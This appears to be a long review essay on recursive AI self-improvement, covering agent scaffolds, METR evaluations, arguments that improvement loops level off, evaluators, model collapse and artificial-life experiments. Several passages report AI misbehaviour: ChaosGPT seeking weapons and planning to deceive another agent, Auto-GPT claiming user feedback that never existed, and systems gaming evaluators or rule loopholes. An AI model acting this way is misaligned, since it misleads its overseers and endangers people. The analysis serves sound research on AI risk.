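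Gwern also argues that agents learn better because they can choose which data to study, which experiment to run or how long to think, and so get more from the same effort. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, reached professional level by learning to predict human moves and became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern adds a "trivial proof" that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions, which makes it a tool.

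The proof is sound for ideal agents, but a real agent has to learn when not to act. Gwern grants that this takes sufficient data, and that agents are harder to build and may need much more computation to train. The proof also covers only performance at the assigned task, not the harm a wrong action can do. Some critics expect most of the intelligence to come from large models trained to predict fixed data, with agents in a more specialized role. That is a fair description of a language model in a scaffold, and it doesn't weaken the economic argument. Gwern expects regulation and fear of disasters to slow the move to agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to be constant.

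The boundary between tools and agents is blurry. Google has a strong incentive to test changes to Google Maps on its users and keep the ones that increase usage and advertising revenue. Drivers follow the routes, which changes road conditions, and Google collects the results as data. Gwern concludes that Google Maps, Karnofsky's standard example of a tool, may already be a "secret agent".

### Many services instead of one agent

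In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Drexler (2019) agrees that AI could speed up AI development with no obvious limit, but denies that this requires an agent. AI research consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as designing training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips, and none of them needs universal competence. Developers can automate them one at a time with bounded services, each of which takes a request, uses limited resources, delivers a result and stops. Drexler's main example is translation. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering, but its task still ends when it delivers the translated text.

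As these services improve, developers use them to build better services, including ones for building AI. This is recursive improvement, although no single system improves itself. Drexler describes it as "stable systems build stable systems". Development also stays separate from use. A developer pools the experience of many deployed copies, then trains, tests and releases a new version. An agent that rewrote itself based on its own experience would have far less to learn from.

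Drexler also argues that a system that could rewrite itself into a superintelligence would first have to be good at building AI systems. Its developers could use that skill in their ordinary research before the system had the broader abilities it would need to seize control. By the time anyone could build a self-transforming agent, AI services could already do everything people might want it for. Agents would then be "useful products, not necessary components" of AI research.

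On this account, the human bottleneck is less of a problem than Gwern suggests. The results of basic AI research, such as a better training algorithm, don't act on the world directly, so people can monitor the work from outside the fast part of the process. Drexler accepts that competition will push people to hand over quick tactical decisions. But strategic decisions are slower and have higher stakes, so people have less reason to hand them over.

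Drexler was largely right about how AI would improve, since laboratories train models centrally and release fixed versions. But the services are much less separate than the theory suggests, because a single general model can translate, write software and run as an agent. Drexler also concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, that some combinations of safe components may behave unexpectedly, and that people will probably build a general agent unless someone actively prevents it. The last concession matters a great deal if Veedrac is right about the loop. Drexler thinks there is little incentive to build self-transforming agents because they are difficult to make and offer nothing that services don't, but if a short script is enough, one curious person can build one in an afternoon.

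### Auto-GPT, BabyAGI and ChaosGPT

People began publishing such loops within weeks of GPT-4's release in March 2023. *The Anatomy of Autonomy*, published in the newsletter Latent Space, dates Auto-GPT to March 30 and BabyAGI to April 2. Both were free Python programs. The user typed an objective, and the program repeatedly called GPT-4 or the weaker GPT-3.5 to create tasks, carry them out and decide what to do next.

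Avram Piltch tested both that April for the technology site Tom's Hardware and found no practical job that either did well. Auto-GPT took about 45 minutes and dozens of steps to make a three-page website for an invented company. Piltch had specified that the company collected no user data, but the privacy policy listed the kinds of data it might collect. While working on a Windows tutorial, Auto-GPT planned to test the text on a sample of users. About ten seconds later it reported that it had refined the tutorial "based on the feedback received", although there were no users. BabyAGI was supposed to write five tutorials, but it wrote one, replaced its whole task list, started again at number one and continued until Piltch stopped it by hand.

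These failures correspond closely to the assumptions in Veedrac's story. Piltch gave permission, and the loops ran. But the model that made the mistakes also had to evaluate the work, so it mistook imaginary feedback for real. BabyAGI behaved as if it had no record of what it had just done.

ChaosGPT, a version of Auto-GPT, ran the same loop with much worse goals. According to *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, a report in Vice, a user instructed it to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. It searched the web for the most destructive weapons, found an article on the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear device, and started a second agent to do more research. The second agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT planned to deceive it into ignoring its instructions, and when that failed, went back to searching the web. Its only effect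 on the world was two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

The AI news site The Decoder reported that ChaosGPT ran on GPT-3.5 and could browse the web, save files and execute code. It had a loop, tools and an extremely harmful goal, so what it lacked was mostly a capable enough model. In *AI Safety Newsletter #2*, the Center for AI Safety attributed its failure to a lack of both intelligence and means.

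METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a more systematic trial. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four simple agents by giving language models some tools, then tested the agents on 12 tasks related to acquiring resources, copying themselves and adapting to new problems. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. The researchers warned that this gave little assurance about the next generation of models, which might have a hundred times as much effective computation.

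### The same kind of loop in late 2026

In 2023 it was hard to tell whether Auto-GPT failed because of its model or its scaffold. Some observers argued that a capable enough model would work in almost any scaffold. On that view, the failure was evidence about GPT-4. Others expected much better results once developers trained models to work inside a scaffold. The SWE-bench results favor the first view, since the choice of model mattered much more there than the choice of scaffold. But there is also support for the second. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training rewards what works. Models trained this way are no longer the pure text predictors of Veedrac's story, and their weights now provide part of what the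 loop was supposed to supply.

On November 20, 2026, METR published new measurements by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks that the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year.

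Progress is slower where nobody can check the answer automatically. Newsroom America reports that METR had models design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

AI also appears less capable in companies' own work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measurements with data from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths are 33 times those that OpenAI observes internally and 41 times those at Google. If real work followed the same trend with a delay, a factor of 33 would mean a delay of about a year and a half. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, so a delay probably doesn't fully explain it.

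A script like Veedrac's would face far fewer obstacles today than in 2022. Current models can write reliable code when a test is available to check it, and many people let them run that code. A scaffold can keep a shared record by saving notes to a file. The steps now in doubt require judgment, such as seeing that the whole system is badly organized or deciding which of many branches to keep. The system in the story improves itself through these same steps. Unless the loop can also retrain the model, every branch has to make these judgments with the same frozen weights.

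## The case that such loops level off

A system like the one in Veedrac's story can keep rewriting its scripts, but the improvements may soon run out if the model inside never changes. Some critics expect even systems that can change every part of themselves to level off. Hanson, the economist, thinks a single program would lack the many small innovations that the rest of the economy supplies. The AI researcher François Chollet thinks intelligence can't grow independently of its surroundings. More recent arguments concern which changes the loop can reach and what its evaluator can measure.

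### Thousands of small insights

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this on a shared blog in 2008, and MIRI later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). ("Foom" is slang for a very sudden rise in an AI's abilities.) Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are good at improving one another. It keeps its main improvements to itself and uses each to make the next, until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. An investor would want strong evidence before believing this plan, and Hanson asked why it should be more believable when the company is an AI. Tools do help improve other tools, but these bursts of improvement usually run out quickly, and Hanson counted at most three in history that greatly changed the growth of the world economy.

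The closest real case Hanson knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help build better tools. Engelbart led a skilled team that worked on this for years and in 1968 demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. Yet the tools don't seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving its own tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because a good tool requires thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones. The small ones usually come from a big community of builders and users.

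Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop improved the tools but not the most important part, the brains that designed them. He saw the same pattern throughout the history of life. Most products of natural selection, such as cats and butterflies, did not change how selection works. The few developments that did, such as sexual reproduction, each began an era of much faster change. An AI that could rewrite all of itself would have no part that stayed fixed, so past growth rates would be a poor guide to its speed. A weak AI, however, would gain no more from this ability than a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain.

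Hanson thought this theory fitted history badly. It implies that the arrival of human culture sped up growth far more than farming or industry did, but he judged the three increases to be similar. Writing, a change in how people think, appeared at about the same time as farming, but few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. Scientific thinking had come and gone many times before industry. Hanson guessed that industry depended on networks of specialists, which only a large economy could support. An AI might also be able to change every part of itself but lack the wisdom to make useful changes.

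Yudkowsky replied that farming had affected the improver indirectly, by feeding more people and eventually supporting cities and specialists, who invented writing. This defense makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any large change in how people live will eventually affect how they think.

The two agreed about more than their exchange suggests. Hanson listed conditions that help one competitor pull far ahead, such as a product whose quality depends on a few crucial choices, and others that keep competitors close together, such as leaks of information. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input. Whether one competitor pulls far ahead therefore depends largely on whether AI advances through a few big ideas or thousands of small ones. Language models don't fit either description neatly. Much of their ability comes from a great many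 small insights by other people, as Hanson would expect, but training combines those insights into a single system that any short program can call.

In 2022, a commenter under Soares and Bensinger's post asked why AI should be unusually good at improving AI. The commenter argued that if AI reaches human level in AI research at about the same time as in other skilled work, it will by then be superhuman at many other tasks, and people will still do the parts of the research that it can't. Progress would then accelerate over years, and many firms would share in it. Yudkowsky had once expected a machine with a special sense for code, but the coding models of 2022 had learned to program much as people do. Soares replied that the expectation of a sudden jump didn't depend on self-improvement, and that MIRI had probably confused the point where self-improvement takes off with other thresholds.

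The commenter's argument counts against a sudden explosion inside one program, but it implies that gains across a whole industry would accelerate rather than level off. Its premise has also weakened since 2022, at least for programming. Because code can be checked automatically during training, models may well be better at the programming side of AI research than at most other skilled work.

### Intelligence and its surroundings

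In a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet argued that every intelligence is specialized for a particular body, environment and set of problems. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up without human company don't develop normal human intelligence. Most of what people can do depends on books, tools and institutions, so Chollet expected that a whole civilization would produce superhuman AI, and that no single AI would produce a better one alone. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

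Chollet's claim that there is no general intelligence rested partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no problem-solving method beats chance on average over all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and a poor basis for claims about the limits of AI. Yudkowsky used coin flips to explain why. Laplace's rule of succession predicts that after M heads and N tails, the next flip will be heads with probability

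(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of about two thirds. The rule can learn any fixed bias, and it loses very little on a fair coin. But it can't recognize a strict alternation of heads and tails, which a person soon notices. A person is therefore a more general predictor than Laplace's rule, and the rule is more general than a program that always gives heads a 73% chance. These differences vanish only in an average over all possible sequences, most of which have no pattern, while the real world has many patterns.

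Several of Chollet's other arguments would also rule out things that have already happened. Chimpanzees depend on their surroundings too, yet humans became far more capable. Chollet had noted that people with extraordinary IQs don't take over the world, but their brains are almost the same as everyone else's, so they are weak evidence about a mind with a brain a hundred times as large and a million times as fast. No human could reinvent Go strategy alone and then beat the best players, but AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, did it in three days by playing against itself.

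AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can sometimes do without a culture's accumulated knowledge. But the rules of Go provide a perfect evaluator and unlimited practice, and few other problems offer either. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger on how much experience a mind needs. Chollet gives good reasons to think that a mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but not that it needs a great deal or that getting it must take decades.

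Chollet also pointed to systems that already improve themselves. Better robots build better robots, and investors who make money have more to invest. He argued that bottlenecks and diminishing returns hold such systems to linear or S-shaped growth. As an example, he said that physics advanced no more between 1950 and 2000 than in the half-century before.

*The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet, 2012) had already offered a simple mathematical model of this. In the model, a scientific field has a fixed pool of possible discoveries, each with a random value and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one after another, each with the same amount of effort available, and make the most valuable discoveries that remain. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher's discoveries are worth 801 points, the second's 310 and the third's 246.

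Chollet then considered a self-improving AI working in such a field. Each discovery is worth less than the last by a constant factor, while everything learned so far speeds up the search for the next. If each discovery is worth half as much as the last, the total learned never reaches twice the value of the first discovery, so the AI never becomes twice as fast as it was after that discovery. Its tenth discovery is worth only 1/512 of the first, and because the limited gain in speed can't make up for this decline, its rate of progress falls toward zero.

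The result depends on each researcher contributing a constant fraction of what the previous one did, but Chollet's own simulation gives little support for this. In it, the second researcher contributes 39% as much as the first, and the third contributes 79% as much as the second. Chollet also grants that progress could be exponential at first, and that an infinite pool of discoveries would change the result. New fields open up new discoveries, and although Chollet expects such fields to become harder to find too, that relies on the same assumption again.

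The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related case in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, one essential component that can't improve quickly may hold back a whole system. The *Summary* also cites Thompson and colleagues (2022), who found that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains.

Yudkowsky thought a graph of world economic output was enough to refute Chollet's general claim, because output has grown exponentially despite every bottleneck. But Yudkowsky broadly agreed that science has recently advanced linearly, and blamed human bureaucracies, which a single AI wouldn't have. The economic record shows that feedback can compound for centuries, but it is weaker evidence about one program, because the economy kept drawing in more people, energy and materials.

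Whether growth counts as linear also depends on the scale. A chess program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly in rating, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a factor of about ten for every 400 points. Without a natural scale for intelligence, we can't predict much about what a system will be able to do from the fact that its progress is "linear".

### A limit on what the loop can reach

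Chollet and Yudkowsky both argued mostly from analogies. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, offer a short proof instead. Suppose a quality score V can't go above 1, and round t of revision raises it by an average of η<sub>t</sub>, which is always positive. If the starting score is V<sub>0</sub>, then

η<sub>1</sub> + η<sub>2</sub> + η<sub>3</sub> + … ≤ 1 − V<sub>0</sub>

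because the gains can't add up to more than the room left. An endless series of positive gains can have a finite total only if the gains shrink toward zero. A program that starts at 0.4, for example, can have at most six rounds that each add 0.1 or more. The gains may still jump up and down along the way, and the proof puts no limit on how many rounds the loop takes to get near the ceiling.

The ceiling depends on which changes the system can reach. While that set stays fixed, repeated revision must level off. Gains of at least some fixed size can continue only if the set keeps growing, though growth alone isn't enough. Shrinking gains don't by themselves prove that a ceiling exists. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on shrink toward zero, but their total eventually passes any number.

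Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compare a frozen model to a craftsman whose hands never become more skilled but who can still improve the workshop. An agent might write a script that isolates a test, then reuse it in later rounds to check repairs that it couldn't check before. The agent can then reach more working programs even though its weights haven't changed. If this hypothesis is right, a loop with a frozen model must eventually level off, but its gains could speed up before then. An auditor who checks only whether the weights have changed would miss that acceleration. The argument depends on two assumptions that the researchers don't prove: that rewriting the scaffold can extend an agent's reach, and that each model has a final ceiling under every scaffold it could build.

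If a system picks the best answer from many agents, the result can be no better than the best agent could achieve, however many agents it runs. A majority vote could do better, but only if fewer than half the agents fail on any one task. In a test with 30 agents from one model family, a majority failed on 23 of 55 tasks, and all 30 failed on some tasks. Veedrac's many branches would probably have the same problem.

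The 55 tasks were real bug reports from SWE-bench Lite. Two Claude models, the stronger Sonnet and the weaker Haiku 4.5, worked on each task in mini-SWE-agent for up to four rounds. The researchers tried three kinds of feedback between rounds and repeated everything five times, for 1,650 runs in all. On a scale from 0 to 1, the second, third and fourth rounds raised Sonnet's average score by 0.156, 0.068 and 0.029, and Haiku's by 0.097, 0.036 and 0.033. The choice of model mattered far more than the feedback. Sonnet solved 85–89% of the tasks and Haiku 44–49%, counting a task as solved if the solution passed at least 60% of its tests. The study was too small to rule out an effect of feedback.

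The shrinking gains fit the theory, but they would probably have appeared even if the theory were wrong. Solved tasks can't improve, so they add zeros to the average gain, and the tasks that remain are harder. The loop also stopped as soon as a task passed, so nobody knows what later rounds would have done on those tasks.

The researchers then looked at 401 real sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. In 70% of the sessions with more than one saved change, the amount of code changed fell as the session went on. They found the same pattern, with a somewhat slower decline, in 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools. People tend to write a lot at first and then polish, so a programmer who changes less code toward the end of the day has usually finished the job rather than reached the limits of human ability.

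These tests are also only indirect evidence about self-improvement, because in both the agent was revising a piece of software rather than itself. The quality of its answers could level off on every task while the agent keeps improving from one task to the next.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues proposed a more direct test of their hypothesis but didn't run it. The experiment would give one fixed model four successively richer scaffolds and run every round on the same tasks, even after a success. It would measure both the gain per round and coverage, meaning the share of tasks that at least one of many attempts solves.

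| Scaffold | What the hypothesis predicts |
|---|---|
| No tools | Gains shrink and coverage stops rising |
| Can run tests | The same, but at higher coverage if tests extend the agent's reach |
| Can also search the code | The same, higher again if search extends its reach |
| Can also write tools and keep them | Coverage may keep rising during a run |

If coverage were the same with all four scaffolds, the richer ones would not have extended the agent's reach. Ordinary editing habits would be enough to explain the decline in gains if it followed the same pattern as in the human sessions with every scaffold.

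The obvious objection to the proof is that it assumes a maximum score. A program can't pass more than 100% of its tests, but nobody knows of a similar maximum for skill at science or at designing AI. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues accept that an open-ended goal might not have one.

Yampolskiy's 2015 survey describes several limits that apply to every program. Some problems, such as checkers, have complete solutions, so a perfect player can't improve. There are other problems that no computer can solve. Physics limits how much computation a given amount of matter can perform. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behavior has some property, such as being intelligent. A self-improvement loop therefore can't determine with certainty whether any arbitrary candidate program has such a property, although it can still test candidates.

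None of these limits is known to lie near human ability. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky warns against inferring that something is harmless because it is bounded, and gives the example of a supernova, which is dangerous even though its heat is finite. A frozen model's ceiling is probably much lower than physics allows, but a loop that can train a new model isn't confined to that ceiling.

### What the evaluator can detect

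A loop can reliably improve only what its evaluator can detect. Chen, Wang and Qu rank evaluators from the most to the least trustworthy.

| Evaluator | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Proof checkers and type systems | Accept no false proofs, but apply to few tasks |
| Tests, compilers and benchmarks | A program can pass and still be wrong |
| Trained reward models and AI judges | Only as good as the judge, and lose accuracy as a system optimizes against them |
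| A model's own confidence or consistency | Cheap, but often high when the model is wrong |

A survey of 1,250 papers reports that the strongest self-improvement tends to come with the strongest evaluators, though it did not measure this pattern. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems that use language models to discover new algorithms, rely on the two strongest kinds of evaluator.

Tan and colleagues found 55 such loops across 22 fields, 53 of them in fields where the work can be checked by tests or exact answers, by simulation, or by reproducing a published result. Their count more than doubled in August 2026, but all 33 additions were in fields where work can be checked by tests, exact answers or simulation. Eight fields had no loops. A lack of knowledge doesn't seem to be the main reason, since models do about as well on exam questions in economics, law, history and philosophy as in many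 fields that have loops. But researchers have good reason to start where checking is easy, so the count doesn't show that loops would fail elsewhere.

More direct evidence comes from the Mirror Loop study, which Chen, Wang and Qu describe. Its researchers had models from three companies criticize and revise their own answers for ten rounds, with no outside information. The amount of new information per round fell by 55%. A single outside check in the third round raised it again. That increase suggests that the models had stopped too early, though less change can also mean that an answer is finished, as in the human programming sessions.

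Training a model on its own judgments can make the model worse, because it rewards the errors the model is most confident about. A system may also learn to exploit flaws in an evaluator, even an external one.

### Training on its own output

A loop that retrains the model can avoid the limits of frozen weights, but it may damage the model. Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose the rarer parts of what they had learned and then degenerate, a process called model collapse.

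A simplified case shows how models trained on their predecessors' outputs can lose rare content. Suppose a model produces a certain phrase once in every 1,000 outputs, and each successor learns from a random sample of 1,000 outputs from the model before it. The chance that the first sample lacks the phrase is about 37%, in which case the successor never learns it and can't pass it on. Otherwise, the successor copies the phrase's frequency in the sample, which may be higher or lower than before. After five generations, the chance that the phrase has disappeared is about 73%. Because lost phrases don't return, losses accumulate even though no single generation shows an obvious error.

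Something similar can happen when a model generates its own practice problems. It may settle on a narrow range of problems that earn a good score, so the model learning from them is no longer trained on anything new.

Developers can counter model collapse with outside information, either by mixing in human data or by keeping only outputs that pass an independent test. Chen, Wang and Qu report a theoretical argument by Zenil that degeneration follows if the share of outside information falls toward zero. They conclude that completely closed loops degrade, but that no practical system has to be completely closed. Nobody has established how little outside information is enough. A coding agent gets some whenever it runs a program, so model collapse is a poor reason to expect that coding loops must stop.

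Evaluators can improve too, and some systems now revise their tests or judges along with the programs being evaluated. Chen, Wang and Qu describe A-Evolve-Training, which ran the later training of a model with 30 billion weights for several weeks without human help. Partway through, the system detected that some candidates were setting records on its own development score without doing better on an outside measure. It then began treating unusually high development scores as a warning sign. This is good evidence that a loop can correct a misleading evaluator, though the system needed a second, independent measure to find the problem.

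Schaul's position paper on "boundless Socratic learning" claims more generally that a closed system could master any ability, given enough capacity, broad enough experience, and feedback that is informative and matches the goal. A proof checker can supply much of that feedback for theorem proving, but nobody yet knows what would supply it for good judgment about research.

AI research is only partly checkable. Code either runs or fails, and a new training method can be compared with the old one, but the value of a line of research may take years to become clear. In SoundnessBench, a test using 1,099 research proposals scored by human reviewers, twelve leading models consistently overestimated how sound the proposals were. A loop might improve a model's ability to judge soundness, because that ability can be measured. Chen, Wang and Qu think it is harder to decide which questions to ask and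 when to abandon them. Even the best evaluators in their ranking don't help with this, because they all take the goal as given.

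## Can a program improve itself from almost nothing?

A loop that levels off around a frozen model still starts with a capable model. The small-seed view claims that a program could improve itself starting with far less. Since the 1970s, researchers have built programs that bear on this claim, all without a trained model. Several produced results their programmers had not thought of, but none kept improving outside the narrow setting people had built for it.

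### Von Neumann's threshold

Von Neumann's conjecture about a critical size was mainly about how complex a machine must be before natural selection can make its descendants more complex still. This was a harder question than how a machine could copy itself. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, von Neumann said in 1949 that self-replication is trivial, since even crystals do it without growing more complex. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, adds that he wanted machines that could also do other useful work, and whose work could become more complex as they evolved.

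*The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* states the conjecture mathematically. It ranks each machine by its ability to produce further machines, and proves that in most cases this rank falls irreversibly from parent to offspring. It also proves that a threshold exists. The proof covers an abstract class of systems, so it doesn't show how large a computer program would need to be.

A simulation called Coreworld shows what falling below the threshold might look like. Its programs shared one memory, and copiers only two instructions long often took over. When the researchers added a more complex working copier, its own copying errors gradually destroyed it.

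### Copiers from random code

Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, tested whether self-copying programs can arise without anyone writing one. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. The programming language was a variant of Brainfuck in which only 10 of the 256 possible byte values were instructions. The computer repeatedly picked two programs, joined them end to end, ran the result and split it back into two, without scoring the programs. While running, a program could overwrite itself and its partner.

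Self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. They took over within 128 rounds in only 3 of 1,000 runs, which suggests that few soups contained a working copier at the start. Even when the researchers switched off random mutation, copiers took over in about half the runs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that copiers arise mostly because programs rewrite one another.

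A follow-up from the same Google team, *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), revises that conclusion. The team built a detector that recognizes a single copier as soon as it appears, instead of waiting for its copies to fill the soup. They then compared the soup with generating random programs.

| Where the programs come from | Average number tested before the first copier |
|---|---|
| The soup | 5,000,000 |
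| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 counted as an instruction | 94,000 |

The soup beats pure chance by a factor of about six. But a person who makes half the bytes instructions does about ten times better than the soup. The value 64 helps further because each program is 64 bytes long, and a copier has to write exactly that far from where it reads. Interaction between programs is still important for spreading copiers once they exist. When Knierim and colleagues blocked programs from building on earlier combinations, copiers still appeared but could no longer take over.

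How easily copiers arise also depends on the language. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, copiers took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest copier that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write by hand took 60 bytes. They devised a variant in which a copier needs only 25, but no copier arose in either version, even after billions of program runs. Whoever chooses the language therefore largely decides whether copiers can arise from random programs.

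*Computational Life* also reports some progress after copying begins. In soups that used the instructions of a real processor, the Z80, early copiers moved a couple of bytes at a time. Copiers that used the Z80's instructions for moving whole blocks of memory later replaced them. This is a real improvement, but only in copying, the one ability that selection favors in such a soup.

### Steps toward a complex ability

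Other experiments start with a program that can already copy itself. The biologist Thomas Ray did this in Tierra, a simulated computer whose programs compete for memory and processor time. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes how the ancestor program Ray wrote by hand diversified through mutation into programs that lived as parasites or in symbiosis. Nobody had programmed these relationships. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues still call the dynamics limited, and the programs had no task beyond surviving and reproducing.

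Avida adds tasks to a similar world. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used it in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to study how a complex ability evolves. The ancestral program had 50 instructions, of which 15 copied the program and 35 did nothing. Each population held up to 3,600 programs. Copying errors changed the programs at random, and a program that performed a logical function on numbers from its environment ran faster and so left more offspring.

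The hardest of the nine functions, EQU, compares two 32-bit strings and marks every position where they match. The only logical instruction available was "nand", and EQU needs at least five nands in the right arrangement. Performing EQU made a program run 32 times as fast, while the simplest functions only doubled its speed.

| What earned a reward | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine functions | 23 of 50 |
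| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
| EQU alone | 0 of 50 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tried nearly twice as many different programs, on average, as those in the first. The programs needed some simpler functions to build on, but no particular one was essential. In one lineage the researchers traced, EQU appeared after 111 steps of mutation and depended on 35 instructions, 22 of which also served simpler functions.

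More computing power is a poor substitute for such steps. Avida has 26 instructions, so each additional instruction that must be exactly right makes random success 26 times less likely. A thousand times as many random tries would therefore make up for only about two more instructions. A loop whose evaluator rewarded only a capable agent would be in the same position as the populations in the last row.

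The experiment also qualifies Yudkowsky's point that evolution keeps only changes that help at once. In the lineage the researchers traced, the mutation just before EQU appeared cut the program's fitness by more than half, but when they reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared. Three of the 23 successful populations depended on a mutation of this kind. A large population can carry a harmful change for a while, but a loop that stores only its best program so far would discard it.

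Lenski and colleagues expected critics to say that they had rigged the experiment by rewarding the simpler functions. They replied that evolutionary theory requires exactly this. Their answer is good for biology, where a rich environment offers many small advantages, but a self-improving program needs someone or something to supply them. In Avida, the researchers supplied nine. A program that already performed all nine functions could gain further only by copying itself more efficiently.

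### Rediscovering machine learning

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) used evolution to find a program that learns, a task closer to AI research. Each candidate program had three parts, for setting up its memory, making a prediction and learning from the correct answer. All three began empty, and the search filled them by choosing from 65 mathematical operations of roughly high-school level, such as multiplying two numbers or taking a sine.

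The search kept a population of programs. In each cycle it picked a few at random, copied the best one and changed the copy. A change could insert or remove an instruction, replace everything in one part, or alter a detail such as a constant. The new program then replaced the oldest. Most tasks were to tell two kinds of object apart in tiny pictures.

Good programs are extremely rare in such a space. Even after the researchers narrowed the search to the necessary operations, only about one random program in ten million learned a simple linear relationship better than a standard method. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on that problem, and on harder problems random search found nothing. In the main experiments, 10,000 processes each tested at least 2,000 programs a second for five days, for a total of more than eight trillion programs per experiment.

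In 13 of 20 experiments, the evolved program beat a simple neural network designed by people. On full-sized pictures, the best program reached 84.1% accuracy, against 82.2% for the network. In an easier setting, where a neural network generated the data and programs could use only a limited set of operations, evolution produced backpropagation, the standard method for training such networks.

Evolution also adapted a working network to particular conditions. When training had to be quick, all 30 runs developed a learning rate that shrinks during training, a technique human engineers commonly use. Only 3 of 30 runs did so when there was plenty of time to train.

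This is impressive for a search that started from empty programs. But the researchers chose the operations, the three-part structure and the tasks, which limited what evolution could produce. Candidate programs could not contain loops or call their own functions, so evolution had to discover every layer of a deep network separately. They also could not express some techniques that the best networks of the time relied on. The researchers had to untangle the evolved code by hand before it would work well on new tasks.

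More importantly for the small-seed view, the search never used the learning programs it found to improve the search itself. Real and colleagues mention earlier attempts to build programs that improve themselves, but write that for their own work they "dropped the self-reflexivity requirement".

### AM and EURISKO

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat made one of those attempts. His first discovery program, AM, appeared in 1976. It started with elementary concepts of set theory and 243 heuristics, rules of thumb for choosing what to explore and judging whether a result was interesting. It worked its way from sets to arithmetic. AM could invent concepts but not heuristics, and its old heuristics became less and less useful as it moved into new areas of mathematics.

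*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a successor meant to remove this limit. EURISKO stored the heuristics it used to make improvements in the same form as its other concepts, so a heuristic could edit other heuristics or itself.

In one case, EURISKO tried to generalize a heuristic by replacing an "and" in its conditions with an "or". The new version was supposed to be relevant more often but never was. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, then kept records of how well they worked. One rule that survived prohibited making that replacement in the conditions of a heuristic.

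EURISKO's best-known success came in Traveller, a war game in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat added 146 concepts by hand, along with a respectable starting fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO then changed the fleet's design, simulated battles between versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into rules that guided later changes. The process took 1,300 hours of computing.

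The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. Other players brought about twenty large ships with enormous guns. In a typical exchange of fire, EURISKO's fleet lost 15 ships and the enemy lost 5, but the losses weakened the enemy's smaller fleet much more. EURISKO's fleet won the national tournament in 1981. The organizers changed the rules to remove the features it had exploited, and a new EURISKO fleet won again in 1982.

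Lenat acknowledged that EURISKO had found loopholes in the rules rather than principles of naval design. For example, damage reduced a crew to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, so the ship could fight as well as before.

Lenat also helped the program win. Every morning he went through the night's results, removed heuristics that looked wrong and rewarded good ones. He gave himself 60% of the credit and the program 40%, and thought that neither could have won without the other.

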